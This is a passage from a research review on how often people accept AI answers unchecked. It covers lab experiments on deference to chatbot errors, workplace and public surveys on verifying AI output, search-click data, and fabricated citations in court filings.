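It made little difference whether people asked for the advice. In Experiment 4, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, like the summaries at the top of many search results, people declined about as rarely as in Experiment 3. They got slightly fewer questions right, but this compares two separate experiments and may mean nothing. There was little room for a bigger effect, because people in Experiment 3 had already asked for the AI's answer on 88% of questions when no money was at stake.

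Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that would give wrong answers. Film details of this kind seldom appear in text online, and the model almost always got the questions wrong. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. They did this because relying on an AI that was usually right would have been sensible, and a drop in "I don't know" responses would then have been no cause for concern.

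This reasoning only partly works. Whether it was sensible to rely on the model depends on what participants had reason to expect of it, and they couldn't have known that it was nearly always wrong. Most people would expect a modern AI system to correctly name the colour of a turtle in a film, and a better model often would have. Judged by outcome, one of the standards in the first section, these participants over-relied on the AI, but many of them may have followed a reasonable strategy. The experiments show convincingly that a wrong answer can replace both a right one and an honest "I don't know", but not that people were foolish to believe it. Marcoccia and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as sharply when the AI is usually right.

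### Shopping and diagnosis

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) used a task closer to what people usually ask chatbots than puzzles or film trivia are. They asked 90 people to imagine running a delivery service and choose between two cars, five times. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and others used an AI search tool built on GPT-3.5, now a very old model.

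The first four pairs of cars were random. The fifth included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, because the AI tool tended to report its cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down. That made the roomier car look like the smaller one. Unlike the errors in the puzzle experiments, this mistake was the tool's own, and a shopper could easily miss it.

People with the AI tool finished faster, ran fewer searches and liked the experience more than people with the search engine. They chose about as accurately when the tool's information was reliable, but over-relied on it when it was wrong. They could search up to ten times per task, but only with the same tool. Participants earned a flat $4 with no bonus for good choices, which gave them little reason to search again.

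Doctors have more knowledge to check an answer against, and they are in the habit of checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT as well as conventional resources. About 70% of them consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

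Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases for the first group and 76.1% for the second. These averages appear to cover all six cases, although the advice was wrong in only three. If the errors affected only those three, reasoning scores on them fell by about 28 points.

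The trial did not include doctors working without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not how many of these doctors would have reached the right diagnosis alone. With 22 doctors in each group, the size of the effect is also uncertain. Still, errors misled some of the doctors even though they were trained, had other resources and were free to ignore the chatbot.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial in which 72 doctors received advice from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Doctors who also saw a reliability rating for each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't. At least some of the doctors' mistakes therefore came from not knowing which advice to doubt, rather than from lacking the knowledge to do better.

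The effects were much larger in an experiment with radiologists, which didn't use a chatbot. Sánchez reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% and 46% correctly. The correct suggestions at the start probably encouraged trust, as any product that is usually right does.

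### Do people defer blindly?

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that people do reject some AI advice, though their standard for accepting it is not very demanding. Participants considered everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after someone online offers $300. They marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

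In one experiment, 663 people judged a dilemma, saw an AI assistant recommend the selfish option, and then judged it again. A third saw good reasons for the recommendation, a third saw only the recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and a third saw absurd reasons, including a prediction by fortune-telling squirrels. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and good reasons moved them no further. Absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues did not predict this reversal and treat it with caution.

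An earlier experiment with 490 people tested whether an assistant's record affected how readily people followed its advice. For half of them, the assistant began with ridiculous answers, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share. These people rated it as much less trustworthy, but when it later gave sensible-sounding advice about a dilemma, they were just as likely to follow it as people who had seen only good answers. This seems to conflict with Jones and colleagues, who found that a bad record did reduce reliance when people received feedback. The difference may be that feedback in that experiment showed people that plausible arguments had been wrong, whereas people who saw ridiculous answers learned only to look out for nonsense.

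Landes and colleagues suggest that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it. If so, they aren't deferring blindly, but most of the wrong answers in the other experiments would pass such a check. For example, "The ball costs 10 cents" would seem good enough with a short, confident explanation. Moral dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so experiments that use them measure how much advice sways people and can't show how often people accept errors.

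Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, offer different evidence that people are selective. They asked 121 people which of three AI advisers they would consult about everyday dilemmas. In 40% of choices, people picked the adviser that reasoned from the participants' own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. In 31%, they picked the adviser that matched them on both counts. People were also warier when the AI had a larger role, refusing all three advisers 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf, compared with 12% when they would only consult it.

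This study shows little about whether people check AI answers, because choosing an adviser is different from accepting its advice, and none of the answers was wrong. The researchers also inferred each person's "favoured" decision from a questionnaire about values, so an adviser that seemed to disagree with someone may have recommended what that person wanted to do. The study is, however, evidence against the idea that people only want an AI that agrees with them, or that they will hand it any task.

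### Good advice that people ignore

People also reject right answers, sometimes in the same experiments where they accept wrong ones. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, participants who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A general warning to trust chatbots less would have helped the trusting participants when the chatbot was wrong, but hurt everyone when it was right.

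*Beyond AI advice* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why people with an AI adviser may do worse than they could: they use too little of its advice, or they cannot tell when it is right. The paper compares how often people follow right and wrong advice. If both rates are low, people are ignoring the AI, and if both are high, they are deferring to it. Only a much higher rate for right advice shows that they can tell good advice from bad.

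Two experiments found very different rates of following AI answers, but in both, people were not much good at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer about 30% of the time when it was right and 28% when it was wrong, a gap of 2 points. In the ordinary condition of Shaw and Nave's Study 3, participants followed 87.6% of right answers and 80.0% of wrong ones, a gap of about 8 points. That gap widened to about 35 points when Shaw and Nave added the bonus and feedback. The rates in the two experiments aren't strictly comparable, because only Schemmer and colleagues left out cases where the person already agreed with the AI.

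How much people defer to AI seems to depend heavily on the set-up. Schemmer and colleagues had people answer first, then showed them an AI answer that they hadn't asked for and that came without an explanation. Shaw and Nave let people ask a chatbot before answering, and it explained its replies. The second set-up is much closer to how people use chatbots, so its high follow rates are probably the better guide to what happens after someone asks a question. However, the chatbot's error rate of about 50% is far less realistic.

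The table below shows the main results on wrong answers. If a study measured accuracy instead of a follow rate, the fourth column gives that.

| Study | Task | AI error rate | Wrong answers followed, or nearest measure | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | Reasoning puzzles | About 50% | 79.8% | Wrong-answer trials in which people opened the chat |
| Same study, recalculated | Reasoning puzzles | About 50% | About 42% | All wrong-answer trials |
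| Study 2 | Puzzles with a 30-second limit | About 50% | 72.3% (74.6% without the limit) | Wrong-answer trials in which people opened the chat |
| Study 3 | Puzzles with a bonus and feedback | About 50% | 57.7% (80.0% without them) | Wrong-answer trials in which people opened the chat |
| All three studies pooled | Reasoning puzzles | About 50% | 73.2% | Wrong-answer trials in which people opened the chat |
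| Jones and colleagues | Two-option questions | 100% in the first four conversations | 48% without feedback, 21% with it | Conversations with the consistently wrong assistant |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Film details | Nearly 100% | Accuracy of 9.2%, against 27.5% without AI | All questions with no money at stake |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Medical diagnosis | 3 of 6 cases | Leading diagnosis right in 76.1%, against 90.5% with error-free advice | All cases, whether or not the doctor consulted ChatGPT |
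| Dratsch and colleagues, described by Sánchez | Grading mammograms | 12 of 40, after 10 right ones | Accuracy of 20% to 46%, depending on experience, against 80% to 82% with right suggestions | Mammograms with a wrong suggestion |

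## How often do people check AI answers in daily life and at work?

In recent surveys, between 8% and 17% of people said they always check AI answers or follow the links in them, and between 12% and just over 40% said they rarely or never do. Most of the others check some of the time. A single survey can often support either an alarming or a reassuring headline. The ranges are wide partly because pollsters ask different questions.

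Almost all of the evidence from daily life and work concerns unchecked acceptance, not over-reliance, because nobody has marked the answers right or wrong.

### Two headlines from one survey

One widely repeated statistic is that two-thirds of employees rely on AI output without evaluating it. It comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page.

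The survey asked how often people had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information" at work. Of the workers who use AI, 34% answered "never", 24% "rarely", and 42% "sometimes", "often" or "very often". The 66% figure counts everyone who didn't answer "never", so it includes both people who never check anything and people who check 99 answers out of 100.

When the same workers reported how often they "verify the accuracy of AI output before using it", 56% said most of the time or always, 40% said rarely or sometimes, and 4% said never. If the same people answered both questions, at least 22% (66 + 56 − 100) usually verify AI output but have also relied on output they hadn't evaluated at least once.

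"Most workers usually verify AI output" would have been as accurate a headline as "two-thirds of workers rely on AI output without evaluating it", but others have repeated the second claim in stronger forms. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites the survey as finding that 66% of employees trust the output of language models without checking it. This wording suggests a habit, but the figure includes people who do so only occasionally. Euronews (2025) reported that 56% of employees had made mistakes at work because they used AI "without subsequent fact-checking", but the survey item asked only about mistakes due to AI.

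That 56% is arguably the more interesting result, because these workers accepted something wrong and later found out. But it too counts anyone this has ever happened to, and it leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. Gillespie and colleagues add that people may have understated their careless use of AI to look better, even in an anonymous survey.

The figures also vary between groups. Among students who use AI, 76% had at some time relied on its output without evaluating it. The University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) put the figure for employees in New Zealand at 51%.

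### Fewer than one in three?

A second popular statistic is that fewer than one in three people check what AI produces. It comes from the consulting firm EY, which surveyed 15,060 people in 15 countries around the start of 2025 and described the survey in *How a license to lead can transform human potential* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Americans are among the least likely to review or edit AI-generated output*, 31% of respondents said they review AI-generated text, images or translations, and 19% said they edit them. The share who said they review ranged from 42% in South Korea to 23% in France and Sweden, with the United States at 24%.

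The meaning of the 31% depends on the wording of the question and the possible answers, and The Decoder gives neither. If respondents ticked items on a list of things they do with AI, the figure shows how many review its output at all, but not how often. The 31% may also be a share of all respondents, including people who don't use AI. In EY's survey, 82% had knowingly used AI in the previous six months, so 31% of all respondents would be about 38% of users. Ryser and colleagues write that fewer than a third of users "regularly" verify AI content, but The Decoder's account doesn't mention regularity.

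### Polls from 2026

Newer polls show more clearly how often people check AI answers, but many come from companies with something to sell. *AI chatbots* (2026), by the security software company F-Secure, surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and Britain in April 2026. Of the chatbot users among them, 29.9% said they regularly check answers, 34.6% only sometimes, and 35.5% rarely or never.

F-Secure leads with the 70.1% who check "only sometimes, rarely, or never". Grouping the people who check sometimes with the regular checkers instead gives 64.5% who check at least sometimes. F-Secure describes the other 35.5% in two ways, as people who rarely or never check chatbot answers and as people who rarely or never check answers that sound confident. The second description covers a narrower habit.

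The same survey also shows how much a question's format matters. When F-Secure asked users about a series of risky behaviours, only 30.9% said they had relied on an answer without checking it. That is less than half of the 66% in the KPMG survey, and lower even than F-Secure's own figure for people who rarely or never check. Some people who hardly ever check evidently don't think of themselves as relying on unchecked answers. They may treat the answers as suggestions, or they may find it easier to choose "rarely" on a scale than to admit to a bad habit on a list.

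Clear Spark Digital's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026), a press release from a marketing firm, reports a survey of 2,127 American adults, also from April 2026. Of those who use AI, 17.4% said they always verify its information and about 12% said they rarely or never do, which leaves around 70% in between. The firm recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Nearly half of the respondents used AI daily and only 2.4% had never used it to find information, so they are probably heavier users than Americans in general.

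Daily users in this survey were less likely than others to say they always verify answers (14%). But Search Engine Journal, describing data from the pollster YouGov, reports that the most frequent users of AI assistants were the most likely to verify. These findings could both be true, since someone who gets twenty answers a day can hardly check all of them but may still check more often than someone who asks one question a week.

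Surveys from research institutes suggest that people check selectively. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, many respondents said they verify AI answers in search results, especially about health or politics. Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, open-ended questions, and 11% described adjusting their trust to the situation. One said they would "never" trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions but relied on it heavily for everyday ones. F-Secure, by contrast, states that people don't check more when the subject is sensitive, but its published results don't compare checking rates for different subjects, so this looks more like an interpretation than a finding.

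### What people count as checking

Much of what people call checking would not catch an error. In Clear Spark's survey, 72% of AI users said they verify answers with Google and 46% said they look at the sources the AI cites, but 41% said they put follow-up questions to the same AI tool. In F-Secure's survey, about one in five of those who check ask the same chatbot again. Asking the same chatbot is a poor safeguard, as the hesitant participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment showed.

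F-Secure also asked what stops people from checking. The most common reason was that they had no reliable source to check against (37.5%), followed by the answer already seeming good enough (34.4%). Only 19.2% said that checking takes too long, and 15.4% didn't know how to do it. These reasons are self-reported, and people who said the answer seemed good enough may often have meant that checking was too much trouble. The first reason is plausible, though, since people often ask a chatbot because they don't know where else to look.

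### Where the 92% claim comes from

The most extreme figure in circulation is the claim that 92% of users "never fact-check the answers they receive". It appears in AI Reliance Test's *92% of People Don't Verify AI Answers* (2026), a post on a website that offers a quiz about trust in AI. The post attributes the figure to "a 2025 report" that it doesn't name.

The report is almost certainly Martin's *The AI Trust Gap* (2025), written for Exploding Topics, a website owned by the marketing software company Semrush. Martin surveyed 1,115 American adults and put the main questions to the 1,027 who had noticed an increase in AI-generated content. Martin asked how often respondents follow the links in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Of the respondents, 7.71% said they always do, 10.97% said they usually do, and more than 40% said they rarely or never do.

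About 92% of Martin's respondents do not *always* click the links in Google's summaries (100% minus the 7.71% who do). This figure was retold as the share of people who never check answers from any AI tool. The retelling treats clicking a link as checking a fact, and it wrongly includes the roughly 40% of respondents who must have said they sometimes follow the links. AI Apps for Authors, a blog for writers, makes the same mistake when it refers to "the 8% of users who do bother to check".

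Two other results from Martin's survey don't fit the claim well. Around 71% of respondents said they had come across at least one significant mistake in an AI Overview, which would be surprising if 92% of them never questioned one. Also, 62.82% of the people who always follow the links said they always trust the summaries, compared with 1.96% of those who never follow the links. If people clicked links mainly because they doubted the answer, those who always click should trust the summaries less. Perhaps the links reassured them, or they wanted to read more. Some may have picked "always" for every question to finish the survey.

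Another survey from May 2025 had the opposite headline. Only 4% of searchers said they don't click from AI Overviews, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Survey*. A reader who saw only these two headlines could conclude that either 92% or 4% of people ignore the sources.

The table shows how the surveys with a frequency scale can each yield two very different figures.

| Survey | Reassuring figure | Alarming figure |
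|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | 56% verify accuracy most of the time or always | 66% have at some time relied on output without evaluating it |
| F-Secure | 64.5% check regularly or sometimes | 70.1% check sometimes, rarely or never |
| Clear Spark Digital | About 88% verify more often than "rarely" | 82.6% don't always verify |
| Martin | Just under 60% follow links at least sometimes | 92.3% don't always follow links |

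For most purposes, the most useful of these numbers is the share of people who rarely or never check. The share who always check is less useful because many AI answers are trivial, and few sensible people would try to check them all. The share who have ever accepted an answer unchecked would include almost everyone.

### What people type to Claude

The AI Fluency Index (Anthropic, 2026), one of the larger studies of conversation logs, covers 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in January 2026. Anthropic's researchers used Claude models to label which of 11 behaviours appeared in each conversation. They associate these behaviours, which include checking facts and questioning Claude's reasoning, with skilled use of AI.

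In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations gave more instructions. For instance, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning, and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

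These figures are differences between two rates, but some press coverage reported them as the rates themselves. ThePrint made this mistake in its headline, *Only 3.1% of AI users question the codes, documents produced by AI* (2026). If, hypothetically, users questioned Claude's reasoning in 15% of ordinary conversations, a drop of 3.1 points would mean they questioned it in 11.9% of conversations with artifacts, almost four times the headline figure. ThePrint also refers to users, but Anthropic counted conversations, and one person may have had many.

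The rates were still low. Fact-checking was the least common of the 11 behaviours, and users questioned Claude's reasoning less often than they told it how to interact, which they did in 30% of conversations. A small drop matters more when the starting rate is low. A fall of 3.7 points from 25% would eliminate about one in seven fact-checks, while the same fall from 10% would eliminate more than one in three.

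Anthropic offers three explanations for the drop:

- Finished-looking work may seem to need no further questioning.
- People may ask for artifacts in tasks where factual precision matters less, such as designing a web page.
- People may check the work somewhere else, by running the code, testing the app or showing the draft to a colleague.

The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers couldn't see checks made outside the chat window. For code, the third explanation seems very likely. A programmer who runs a script, sees it fail and asks Claude to fix it has checked the output in the most effective way available, but the study would probably label this as refining the work, not as checking facts. Users with artifacts were 9.7 points more likely to refine. The drop is more worrying for legal memos and market reports, which can't be tested by running them.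 Separate figures for code and documents would help to show which explanation is right.

The sample probably makes people look more careful than they are, because Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges. Someone who asks one question, copies the answer and leaves would not appear in it. The study also found that users who refined Claude's work were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as users who didn't, but questioning an answer is itself a way of continuing the conversation, so some of that link is nearly automatic.

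### Clicks on search pages

Search engines also let researchers observe behaviour directly, because AI summaries there usually come with links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) describes the browsing of 900 American adults who let researchers record the pages they visited in March 2025. About 18% of their 68,879 different Google searches produced an AI summary.

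| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% of visits | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% of pages | 16% of pages |

The 1% click rate is weak evidence that people accepted the summaries unchecked. Even without a summary, people clicked no search result on 85% of visits. Some who saw a summary will have ignored it, or disbelieved it and searched again. Many will have wanted something trivial, or known enough to recognise the answer as right. The 8% who clicked an ordinary result may also include people who were checking the summary against another page, which is at least as good a check as opening one of the summary's own sources.

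The two kinds of page are also hard to compare because different searches produce them. Summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop wants to visit its website and will click with or without an AI summary, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg may be content with a sentence. The gap between the 8% and 15% click rates therefore partly reflects what people were looking for.

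Pew's researchers also had to reconstruct what people saw. They reran the same searches in April, and by then some summaries may have changed or appeared for the first time. According to PPC Land (2025), Google rejected the study for its "flawed methodology" and for a set of searches it called unrepresentative. Google has an obvious interest in the matter, but its objection to the mix of searches is fair if the aim is to measure the effect of the summaries. The objection matters less for the 1% figure, which only describes how rarely these people opened the links in a summary.

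A newer figure looks much higher. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a British survey by the polling company Ipsos in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. Both figures could be true even if the country and product were the same. If four people each see 25 answers and one of them clicks a single link, 25% of the people have clicked but only 1% of the answers led to a click. Ipsos ran the survey for online publishers to measure the visitors they lose when people don't click, not whether people believed the answers.

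### Advice from organisations

People also get AI answers through organisations they already deal with, for example from an airline's customer-service chatbot, a hospital's medical assistant or an employer's internal search tool. They might check these answers less because they assume the organisation already has. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the research on this and found few direct studies in real settings. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks that resemble such advice.

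Blanchard and colleagues distinguish skepticism, the recognition that an answer may be wrong or need checking, from verification and reliance. All 18 studies they list examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. When a warning or design change reduces reliance in such a study, researchers often infer that people became more skeptical or checked more, without observing either. An organisation that wants to know whether its customers check its chatbot's answers will find very little evidence in this literature.

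One of the 18 studies shows why final results are a poor measure of whether people check AI answers. Blanchard and colleagues report that Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios. Language models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using whatever resources they normally would. Poor checking can't explain much of that gap, because anyone who copied a correct diagnosis would have scored well. More likely, people left out important details when describing the symptoms, or failed to pick out the right answer from the model's response.

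CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* reports that 35% of American workers rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. In a survey of executives and investors described in FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*, more than one in four executives said that people had found AI errors in information that had already reached the board or an outside audience. The second figure comes close to measuring over-reliance, since everyone who should have caught these errors missed them. But it doesn't show how often errors get through, because an executive whose company missed one error counts the same as one whose company misses them every week.

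### Invented citations in court

The best-documented failures to check are in court filings. Many similar cases have followed *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case involving six invented decisions. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of legal decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, around 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal technology company.

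Lawyers account for about 39% of the American cases. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Many of the other cases involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to look up a case or even that a chatbot can invent one. Courts often give them only a warning.

Lawyers tend to fare worse. Several of the fines in Charlotin's list from spring 2026 are between $1,000 and $2,500, often with compulsory training or a referral to the state bar, which regulates lawyers. In one case, described in UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026), a court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 towards the other side's legal fees and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise.

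People whose job was to examine citations have also missed invented ones. Charlotin attributes the AI use in *Payne v. State*, decided in Georgia in May 2026, to both a prosecutor and a judge. The state's supreme court vacated the trial court's order and imposed a six-month suspension from appearing before it. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's decision because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

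Blanchard and colleagues report that courts have generally treated false citations as lawyers' failures to verify their work rather than as excusable software errors. One American state changed its court rules in 2026 to require that filings include verification that the legal authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

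The second half of that requirement is harder to meet than the first. Pfefferkorn, who has analysed which lawyers appear in the database, notes that it covers several kinds of error besides invented cases, including false quotations from real cases and misrepresentations of what they decided. A lawyer can catch an invented case by searching for its name in a legal database. Catching a false quotation means opening the decision and finding the passage, and catching a misrepresentation means reading and understanding the decision.

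Answers from specialist legal software also need checking. Some of the filings on Charlotin's list came from legal research products such as CoCounsel, and UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found false information in 17% to 33% of the answers from tools that retrieve real legal documents before responding.

These cases prove that people submit AI output without checking it properly, even when their licence to practise is at risk, but they don't show how often. The rate is unknown because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. The 361 decisions involving American lawyers in 2026 are already 74% more than in all of 2025, but if the number of AI-assisted filings had doubled over the same period, lawyers would have become slightly more careful per filing.

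A case enters the database only if someone notices the false citation and a court then writes about it. Charlotin does not try to track the wider set of fake citations in court filings. The count would rise as judges become more alert to the problem and lawyers use automated tools to test their opponents' references (Charlotin has built one), even if nobody's habits changed.

Courts are also unusually good at exposing such errors. Citations refer to public documents that anyone with access can look up, and the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to check them. An invented market figure in an internal report may never be found, because no opponent is looking for it.

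## How much depends on the person asking?

When people are free to look answers up, many do so every time or never. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time, and a browser extension recorded the pages people opened. Of the 199 people, 82 opened at least one page that wasn't another AI tool for every question, and 63 never opened one. Differences between people explained much of the variation in checking, and differences between questions almost none. People checked right and wrong answers about equally often.

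This is good evidence that checking is partly a habit people already have. But the six questions were similar and had the same small sum at stake, so people who check only when the stakes are high had no reason to treat one question differently from another.

### Trust, reasoning and knowledge

The table shows how strongly several traits predict acceptance of a chatbot's answers. Each figure is the odds ratio for someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the trait, which is higher than about 84% of people. A ratio of 2 means the odds of accepting the answer double, and a ratio below 1 means they fall.

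| Trait | Following wrong answers (Shaw and Nave, Study 1) | Following any answer (Shaw and Nave, Study 2) | Agreeing with wrong answers (*The Decision to Verify*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 3.47 | 2.51 | 2.03 |
| Enjoyment of effortful thinking | 0.74* | 0.84* | – |
| Reasoning ability | 0.23 | 1.09* | – |
| Familiarity with the topic | – | – | 1.52 |
| Knowledge of chatbots | – | – | 0.86* |

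*Not statistically significant.

Trust in AI is the only trait that predicts acceptance in all three columns. An odds ratio of 3.47 means that if an average person follows 80% of wrong answers, someone one standard deviation more trusting follows about 93%. But participants in both projects rated their trust after the task, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot. Trust also helps when the chatbot is right, and across all six questions in *The Decision to Verify*, trusting people were about as accurate as everyone else.

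The evidence on reasoning ability is less consistent. In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, people who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test were much less likely to follow wrong answers, but in Study 2 scores did not predict how often people followed answers. The Study 2 analysis combined right and wrong answers, so the effects may have cancelled out if good reasoners followed more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones. Even so, the abstract's statement that people with lower reasoning scores surrendered more "across studies" is stronger than the separate results support.

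Psychologists call the enjoyment of effortful thinking "need for cognition", and *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats it as a stable personality trait. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who scored higher on it opened the chat less often and were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Once they had opened the chat, they were not reliably better at resisting its errors. Jones and colleagues tested an assistant that argued for assigned answers and found a small effect. The assistant's success rate fell by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition.

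Knowing a subject should help people catch wrong answers, but feeling familiar with it may not. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who said they were familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with a wrong answer about it, perhaps because a plausible error fitted what they half remembered. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, confidence gave some protection to people who started with the right answer. The assistant talked them out of it in an estimated 82% of cases if they were 50% confident, and still did so in 60% if they were 90% confident.

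### The survey of 319 knowledge workers

The most cited evidence on attitudes at work is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly to describe three tasks they had done with it. For each task, people said whether they had thought critically, and rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves on five-point scales.

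People reported critical thinking in 555 of 936 examples, or 59%. The odds that they reported it roughly halved with each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task. The odds rose by about 30% with each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do it, and by about 36% with each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. People who generally reflect more on their work also reported more critical thinking.

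General trust in AI made no difference once the researchers accounted for these factors, although trust had a strong effect in the experiments. The survey also measured confidence in the AI at each task, which probably captured most of the same attitude. The survey's tasks ranged from tidying up an email to writing about medical treatment. The same person may check one and not the other, which six similar trivia questions could hardly reveal.

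The participants' own explanations suggest that lack of motivation is only part of the problem:

- 83 of the 319 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI.
- 55 said the task was trivial.
- 44 lacked time, including a salesperson who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job.
- 58 described difficulty inspecting the answer, for instance because they didn't know the subject.
- 72 had trouble improving an answer even after seeing that something was wrong with it.
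- 11 said that checking wasn't their job.

The survey can't show that AI makes people think less, though it is often read that way. It didn't measure how the same people thought before they used AI, and it relies on what they remember and are willing to admit. It also counts setting goals and rewriting prompts as "critical thinking", so the 59% is not a rate of checking. The link with confidence may reflect good judgment. Someone who is confident that a chatbot can correct the grammar in an email is probably right, and has little reason to think hard about the result.

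### When is a check worth the trouble?

The first section compared the cost of checking with the expected loss from an error, on the assumption that a check always finds the error. Without that assumption, checking pays when:

- *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check finds the error, *L* is the loss from acting on the error, and *c* is the effort of checking. Suppose an assistant is wrong 10% of the time, and a two-minute check finds 80% of its errors. The check is worthwhile if acting on a wrong answer would waste more than 25 minutes. If the assistant is wrong only 1% of the time, that threshold rises to 250 minutes.

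The share of errors a check catches, *d*, depends heavily on the person. A lawyer might find 80% of the errors in a contract summary, while someone with no legal training might find 20%. With a 10% error rate, a two-minute check by the untrained person is worthwhile only if a mistake would waste more than 100 minutes. Checking can therefore be least worthwhile for the people who most need protection from errors. They may do better to ask someone who knows the subject than to reread the answer themselves, even though that takes more time or money.

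Stein makes a similar point in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay that credits three AI tools as co-authors. Because checking takes effort, Stein considers it efficient in many situations to accept answers unchecked, but worries about users who can't recognize a good answer or notice when something has gone wrong.

Ordinary web searches can have a low *d* too. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who opened more non-AI pages were not detectably more accurate, even when the chatbot was wrong, though most people would count opening those pages as checking. The researchers had chosen questions on which search results are confusing, so searches probably work better on average.

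The rule also leaves out the chance that a check makes people abandon a right answer. Suppose an assistant is wrong 1% of the time, and a check finds 80% of its errors but wrongly overturns 1% of its right answers. Out of 10,000 answers, checking would remove 80 errors and introduce 99. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, checking would do more harm than good even if it took no time. (The 1% is invented, but it shows how little a check can afford to mislead once an assistant is very accurate.)

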